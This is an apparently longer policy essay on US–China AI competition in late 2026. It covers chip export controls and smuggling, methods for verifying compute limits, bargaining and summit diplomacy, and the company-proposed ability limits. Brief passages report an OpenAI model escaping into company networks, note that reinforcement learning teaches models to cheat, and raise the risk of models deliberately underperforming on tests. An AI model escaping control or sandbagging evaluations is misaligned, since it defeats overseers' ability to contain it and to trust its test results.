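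The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mainly restricts Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips. They could not buy the best chips, but they could use them over the internet in somebody else's data centre. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply a Chinese company with a significant volume of computing power from advanced chips. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion, though American companies that report on their use are exempt.

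McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, welcomes the rule as a ban on renting large quantities of chips to China. The rule is somewhat weaker than a ban, because officials will consider remote-access licences case by case. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

### What is known about smuggling

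In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time that the company's advanced chips had been smuggled to China (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

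Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. McGuire, drawing partly on New York Times reporting, describes how it grew. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States had blocked sales to Chinese-owned companies everywhere, a new Singaporean company took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. With a large commitment from Alibaba as a customer, it then raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips, which its suppliers could sell without a licence because Megaspeed was not Chinese on paper.

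Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from Nvidia's other customers. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not answer for who his customers sold to. Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoted in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), also wanted to know why the government had let this happen.

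McGuire thinks the most important question was how many chips reached China, and Huang did not answer it. The uncertainty affects every estimate of the American lead. If the number was small, Chinese developers came within a few months of the frontier on very little hardware, and tighter controls may not slow them much. If it was large, they relied partly on chips that stricter enforcement could have kept from them.

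The controls still have gaps. According to McGuire, they do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States, so American suppliers can sell AI chips without a licence to Aivres, an affiliate of a Chinese server maker that is on a trade blacklist. He expects Congress to pass further measures by the end of 2026. The AI Overwatch Act would keep Blackwell chips from China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would stop exports of an advanced type of chip-printing machine made by the Dutch company ASML.

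### Have the controls worked?

The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed in the first half of 2026, more than three years after the chip controls began. The controls therefore did not stop China from catching up in models, but they may have slowed it down. Liang's complaint in 2024 suggests that the chip shortage was already a constraint by then, though smuggling, renting and distillation reduced its effect.

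In late 2026, the United States put pressure on all three of these at once for the first time. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with two of the leading developers. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model in November but fell behind, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major models, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the same pressure on both chips and distillation.

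These accounts are anonymous, and companies that want the rule relaxed have reason to exaggerate the harm. But the mechanism is plausible. Distillation partly substitutes for compute, since copying a good answer takes less work than discovering it, so losing both should hurt more than losing either alone. If Moonshot released a model only once a year and was still just two months behind on release day, its average lag would rise from five months to eight. Its lag on release day would probably grow too.

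The controls have probably also sped up Chinese chip-making. A company that cannot rely on Nvidia has good reason to buy from Huawei, and its orders pay for better Chinese chips. However, China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and it has sometimes turned down American chips it could have had. The Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator told large technology companies in September 2025 to stop buying a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Looser controls might therefore do less to keep China dependent on American chips than their supporters hope.

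Controls on chips increase demand for Chinese chips. Controls on chip-making tools help offset this by making it harder for Chinese factories to meet that demand. How quickly the chip controls backfire depends largely on how well the tool controls keep limiting Chinese production.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference this makes. Without controls, China imports 20 units of compute a year and makes 5, and its production grows 20% a year. With controls, it imports only 5 units a year, but its production grows 60% a year if it can get the tools it needs and 40% if it cannot.

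| Year | New compute without controls | With controls, production growing 60% | With controls, production growing 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 27 | 18 | 15 |
| 5 | 30 | 38 | 24 |
| 7 | 35 | 89 | 43 |

If transformative AI arrives in the third year, the controls have helped the United States whether or not Chinese factories can get chipmaking tools. If the factories can get the tools, the controls have backfired by the fifth year, because China's yearly supply of compute is then higher than it would have been without them. China's total stock of compute is not higher until the seventh year. If the tool controls hold, China's yearly supply in the fifth year is still lower than it would have been without controls.

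For someone who expects a short window, the most valuable measures are therefore those that deny China compute now, such as the limits on renting and stricter action against smuggling. Selling H200s is then hard to justify, because it gives Chinese developers compute when it matters most in return for weakening Huawei later. For someone who expects a long window, controls on chip-making tools matter most, and selling chips would make sense only if China let its companies become dependent on them.

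Both also have to allow for the hostility that the controls may cause in China. Huxiu's article is a translation of an American think-tank report that put China 3–12 months behind and warned of the dangers of Chinese AI. In a note, the editor tells Chinese readers that such security warnings are ultimately a way of lobbying the American government to suppress China.

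## Could an agreement be verified, and will the governments make one?

Uncertainty over how many chips smugglers have taken to China would also make an agreement harder to verify, because a limit on compute is of little use unless each government can tell how much the other has. Inspectors would have to count the chips, confirm what the declared ones are doing, and search for hidden ones. Counting could start within months, but equipment that reliably stops a data centre from training new models would take years. The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk and to warn each other of accidents.

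### Counting the chips

Advanced AI chips are easier to track than most dangerous goods because a few companies design them and factories in Taiwan make most of them. In a registry like the one Marsh proposes, the factory could record each chip's serial number, and each owner would report where the chip was installed and any later sale.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose a country declares a million chips and has secretly moved 1% of them elsewhere. An inspector who asks to see 300 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the country has moved only 0.1%, the inspector has to check about 3,000 for the same chance. The visits must come at short notice, or the owner could bring the missing chips back in time.

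Random checks do not help with chips that never entered the registry, such as smuggled ones and those that Chinese factories made before the deal. Inspectors would have to compare the silicon and memory that a factory bought with the chips it reported making. Nuclear inspectors did something similar in South Africa in the early 1990s, when they compared the country's stock of enriched uranium with the operating records of the plant that made it. That took about two years, with a government that wanted to cooperate and better records than smugglers keep.

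A chip could also help to prove where it is. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a message and its reply take 4 milliseconds in total, the chip can be at most 600 kilometres away. That is enough to tell Singapore from mainland China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install, but a smuggler would not install it. A compulsory version would need a secret key inside each chip that even a state laboratory could not extract and copy.

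Satellite images and electricity records provide a separate check. An advanced chip, including its share of servers and cooling, uses roughly 2 kilowatts. A site with 100,000 chips therefore needs about 200 megawatts, as much as a small city, along with power lines and cooling equipment that are visible from orbit. A site with 1,000 chips needs only 2 megawatts and could be mistaken for a factory.

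### Checking what a data centre does

From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors can count the racks and trace the cables, but they need access to the computers to see which program is running. The owner has good reason to refuse, because a Chinese inspector with free access to Anthropic's machines, for example, could steal the model being inspected.

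Yonadav Shavit suggested a way round this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep records of how it trained that model. An inspector could later pick a snapshot and ask the developer to show that the recorded training produces it. This could be done in a sealed room, on computers that both sides had examined, with only a yes or no coming out. But large training runs rarely give exactly the same result twice, so inspectors would have to agree on how much difference to tolerate.

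Marsh's alternative is to refit a data centre so that it can run models but not train them, which requires less trust in the developer's records. Thousands of chips exchange data constantly while training a large model, but a much smaller group can run the finished model alone. Engineers could therefore remove the fast links between groups and leave only a slow connection for questions and answers. A device at the entrance could admit only models on an approved list.

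Reinforcement learning complicates this, because much of it is a model producing answers and having them graded, which resembles ordinary use. A developer could try to do that part in a refitted data centre and the rest elsewhere. The refit also would not stop thousands of copies of an approved model from doing AI research. They might invent a better training method, although their owners would need somewhere else to test it at scale.

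Each side would also worry that the other's monitoring devices were spying on it. The two countries could build the devices together, let each side take apart a random sample, and install the rest. Mauricio Baker, Miles Brundage and colleagues reviewed such ideas in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and found six largely independent approaches, some built into chips, some attached to them and some based on people, such as whistleblowers. They thought states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with these approaches, but many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against a serious attempt to defeat them.

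### Looking for hidden sites

A secret data centre needs chips, electricity and staff, and each can expose it. A customs officer may notice a shipment, a satellite may pick up unexplained heat, or an engineer may talk. If each of these had an independent 30% chance of exposing the site in any year, the chance of exposure would be about 66% in the first year and 96% within three years. In practice they are less independent, because a government that is good at hiding shipments is probably also good at choosing discreet engineers.

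Whether three years is soon enough depends on the size of the hidden site. According to the estimates for Plan A, a project small enough for China to hide would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, so even mediocre detection would be enough. If better methods let the same site reach one in a year, the other side would have a one-in-three chance of finding out too late.

### How better algorithms weaken the limits

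Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. A limit on compute therefore gets weaker every month, even if everyone obeys it. If training a dangerous system takes *m* times as much compute as the limit allows, and the amount needed halves every *h* months, the system can be trained within the limit after *h* × log₂ *m* months.

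| Compute needed halves every | Limit is a tenth of what is dangerous | Limit is a hundredth of what is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 16 months | 53 months | 106 months |

AI that speeds up research could move the world towards the top row, and an agreement that slowed research could move it towards the bottom row. Making the limit ten times stricter would add only another 27 months at the pace Epoch AI found.

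Negotiators could keep lowering the limit to compensate, but a limit that started at 100,000 chips and halved every eight months would fall to about 1,000 after four and a half years, and satellites struggle to find sites that small. This is a good reason to treat compute limits as a way of gaining time. It also explains why some proposals restrict research or the abilities of finished models too, though inspectors would find either much harder to check than a building full of chips.

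### How long it would take

The times in this table are rough estimates for two governments that want the system to work.

| Part | What exists in late 2026 | What is missing | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips | Makers' sales records and export licences | Full Chinese records and a count of smuggled chips | Months to start, one to two years to rely on |
| Satellite and power checks | Satellites and intelligence agencies | A reliable way to find small sites | Usable now |
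| Visits to declared sites | Experience from nuclear arms control | Agreed procedures and trained inspectors | About a year |
| Refit that blocks training | Designs | Tested equipment and a few thousand installers | Two to three years |
| Chips that resist tampering by a state | Protection against ordinary thieves | New designs, and the replacement of older chips | Five years or more |

If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, neither the refit nor the new chips will be ready. The two governments would need a rule simple enough to verify with crude tools. They could, for example, switch off their largest data centres, which would be easy to verify because satellites can detect a building cooling down. But this would be extremely disruptive, since the same buildings serve hundreds of millions of people. A less disruptive rule, under which companies keep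 selling today's models but train no new ones, would need verification equipment that does not exist yet. Work on the refit is therefore worth funding even if no deal is in sight, because it would give a future president an option between a shutdown and doing nothing.

Inspections can also stop long before a treaty ends. New START allowed the United States and Russia to inspect each other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. They paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, although the treaty lasted until 2026.

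### The bargaining problem

Even perfect verification would not give either government a reason to sign. Each will compare the deal with what it expects to get if the talks fail. A bigger American lead makes that outcome worse for China and better for the United States, so China becomes keener to sign and the United States less keen.

Suppose a deal is worth 100 in total, a number invented for illustration. The two countries bargain over how to divide it, and each refuses any share worth less than what it would get without a deal.

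| Situation | American fallback | Chinese fallback | American shares that both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The countries are level | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| The United States is well ahead | 65 | 15 | 65 to 85 |
| It is well ahead, but both see more danger in racing | 45 | 5 | 45 to 95 |
| It is well ahead, but China does not believe it | 65 | 40 | None |

When the countries are level, they can agree to split the benefits equally. Once the United States is well ahead, a deal is still possible, but it has to give the Americans more than an equal split. People who want to build a lead and then negotiate as equals are asking a future president to accept less than the United States could get with its lead. Evidence of danger lowers what both countries can expect without a deal, so in the third row the United States would accept an equal split again, even though it is still well ahead.

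The last row is the most worrying, because two governments can fail to agree if each merely thinks it is in the stronger position. There are signs of this. After the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in making its own AI chips. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) claimed in the summer that Washington had asked for talks because it feared that China was gaining the advantage. Both claims may have been meant to impress an audience. But if each government believes its own side's claim, each will expect better terms if it waits.

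Verification can also help here, since a chip registry would show each government how many chips the other has. But a country has a reason to refuse the count if its rival overestimates its supply.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. At their summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to hold a government dialogue on it, according to the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They did not say publicly what the dialogue would cover. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

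The two governments then gave the subject to their trade negotiators. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this is practical because the trade teams meet often and have kept talking through other disputes. Diplomats and science officials had handled an earlier round of AI talks, which followed a summit between Xi and President Biden in San Francisco. The analysis also predicts that the new arrangement will pull the talks towards trade questions such as export controls. That could help, since a serious agreement would have to be about chips, but a negotiator who is also responsible for soybean sales may trade away a safety measure for something else.

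The dialogue's first session took place during the latest round of trade talks in the United States, according to a 24 September statement by China's commerce ministry reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first official dialogue on AI between the two countries since Trump returned to office, as Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had said it would be.

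Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced the clearest commitments of the year. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House's official fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). In the quoted passage, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another session by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. China confirmed both in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "Super Intelligence", but Xinhua still called it artificial intelligence.

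Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Those would presumably include an AI system attacking a power grid, but it is less clear that they would include an American model escaping into a few company networks, as OpenAI's did in the summer. An American company might also not want Beijing to hear about such an escape. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

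The channel is still worth having, since it could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them. The summit also sped up work on military crisis communications. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

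None of this makes the race less close in the way that matters most, because neither country has to slow down and pausing would be no safer for either than before. The dialogue may reduce enmity a little, and it gives the two governments a starting point if they ever want limits. The United States has been careful to keep it small. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

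### What happened in Shenzhen

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November, before the next summit, that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that neither should have illusions about their differences. Shared testing methods would be a step towards verification, because inspectors from two countries cannot enforce a limit on dangerous abilities until they agree on how to measure those abilities.

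Trump and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American rule on renting chips.

Trump told the APEC leaders that AI was almost completely good, with some bad elements that needed careful management. He then rejected regulation, but news reports differ on which kind. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, says he opposed "globalist" regulation. If he opposes only global rules, he could still accept a deal with China alone or a domestic law. "Globalist" fits better with what Kratsios had written in September, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global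 AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also describes the remark as being about global rules. Under either wording, Trump seems unlikely to accept limits on capability, because he went on to say that he would not allow anything to "control and stifle" the technology.

Anadolu reports that Trump also called AI the biggest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution. That is close to the definition of transformative AI, so he opposes limits even though he considers the technology important.

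According to the official Chinese account of their meeting (Xiong 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*), Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and make sure that it always stays under human control. His position fits the bargaining model's prediction that the country behind in chips will be keener on cooperation. But China gives up nothing by calling for human control, and Xi did not offer to limit training or admit inspectors. In his speech to the APEC leaders, he described AI as an engine of growth and urged them to adopt it more widely.

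The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese account does not mention this agreement, although Xi's remarks about human control are compatible with it. A week later Udinmwen wrote that neither side had explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

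The pledge has a precedent in the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more weapons, which makes it more ambitious and much vaguer. An officer who approves a list of targets without reading it would count as "involved", and each government can decide for itself which actions are "major". The pledge would be harder to verify than any limit on data centres, because a drone that needs human approval to attack looks the same as one that does not, and its owner can change the software in minutes.

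If both governments keep the pledge, it reduces one danger that Rendall and colleagues describe, in which a country falling behind lets machines make launch decisions. The pledge does not affect how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

### After Shenzhen

In their September agreement, the two governments promised another session of the dialogue by November. As of early December, neither appears to have announced that it took place. The two presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen, and officials may have met there without saying so, but a conversation between leaders is a poor substitute for a working session between people who know how to test a model. A delay of a few weeks would be normal in diplomacy, but it would still be a slow start for talks about a technology that some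 forecasters expect to outdo human researchers within a year or so.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami, where the United States is hosting a summit of the G20, a group of large economies, on 14 and 15 December. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (Global Governance Media, 2026) includes "super intelligence" among the summit's themes, but under the heading of innovation that benefits everyone. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington was stripping down the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two presidents. The agenda for their own meeting is already full, because they left tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce unsettled in Shenzhen.

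The Miami talks would be a modest success if the governments defined an AI incident, named an office at each end of the channel, or set a date for the next session. The governments are very unlikely to agree to count chips.

Britain hopes to do more when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He called for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

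Verification needs disclosure and independent checks, and the Compact could settle definitions that the United States and China have left open. Both countries could probably sign a sentence about human control, because their leaders already talk that way. But Trump has said he will not allow the parts that would have any effect. Britain has no veto over American or Chinese developers, and even a quick negotiation would last well into 2027. The Compact is therefore unlikely to make the race less close in the short term, though it could make a later agreement quicker to reach.

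### Limits proposed by the companies

On the day Burnham made his proposal, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies set limits themselves. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going past a limit, and the companies would then move on to the next limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

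Unlike a cap on compute, a limit on ability does not weaken as algorithms improve, because it restricts what a model can do rather than the chips used to build it. But the companies would need a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Before seeing each word in a passage, the model assigns probabilities to the words that could come next. If it gave the *n* words that actually came next probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *pₙ*, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*). A model that gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, so it was on average as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely words.

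Perplexity is attractive because it usually falls smoothly as developers add compute and data, so a company can predict it before training finishes. Scores on tests with right and wrong answers tend to jump, and the best models eventually get nearly everything right.

Anthropic replied within the week with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures on the measure and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious, because a model trained by reward to hack computers or run experiments can become far more dangerous without predicting text any better. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more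 capable through reinforcement learning, the kind of training that teaches models to cheat. To catch this, the companies would also have to test what models can do, and guard against models that deliberately do badly on the tests.

Even so, this was a more direct attempt to slow the race than anything the two governments agreed in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were now publicly discussing how to measure a limit, which partly met David Sacks's challenge. Sharing figures is also a small exercise in verification between rivals. But neither company had committed to stop at any particular number. Outside assessors would also have to test unreleased models, or a company could exceed a limit in private.

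The proposal could make the race between American companies less close but the race with China closer, because American companies would use up their lead while waiting at a limit unless Chinese developers joined them. With a lead of only a few months, the American companies would have to show quickly that their safeguards were adequate, persuade China to accept the same limit, or let a Chinese company pass the limit first.
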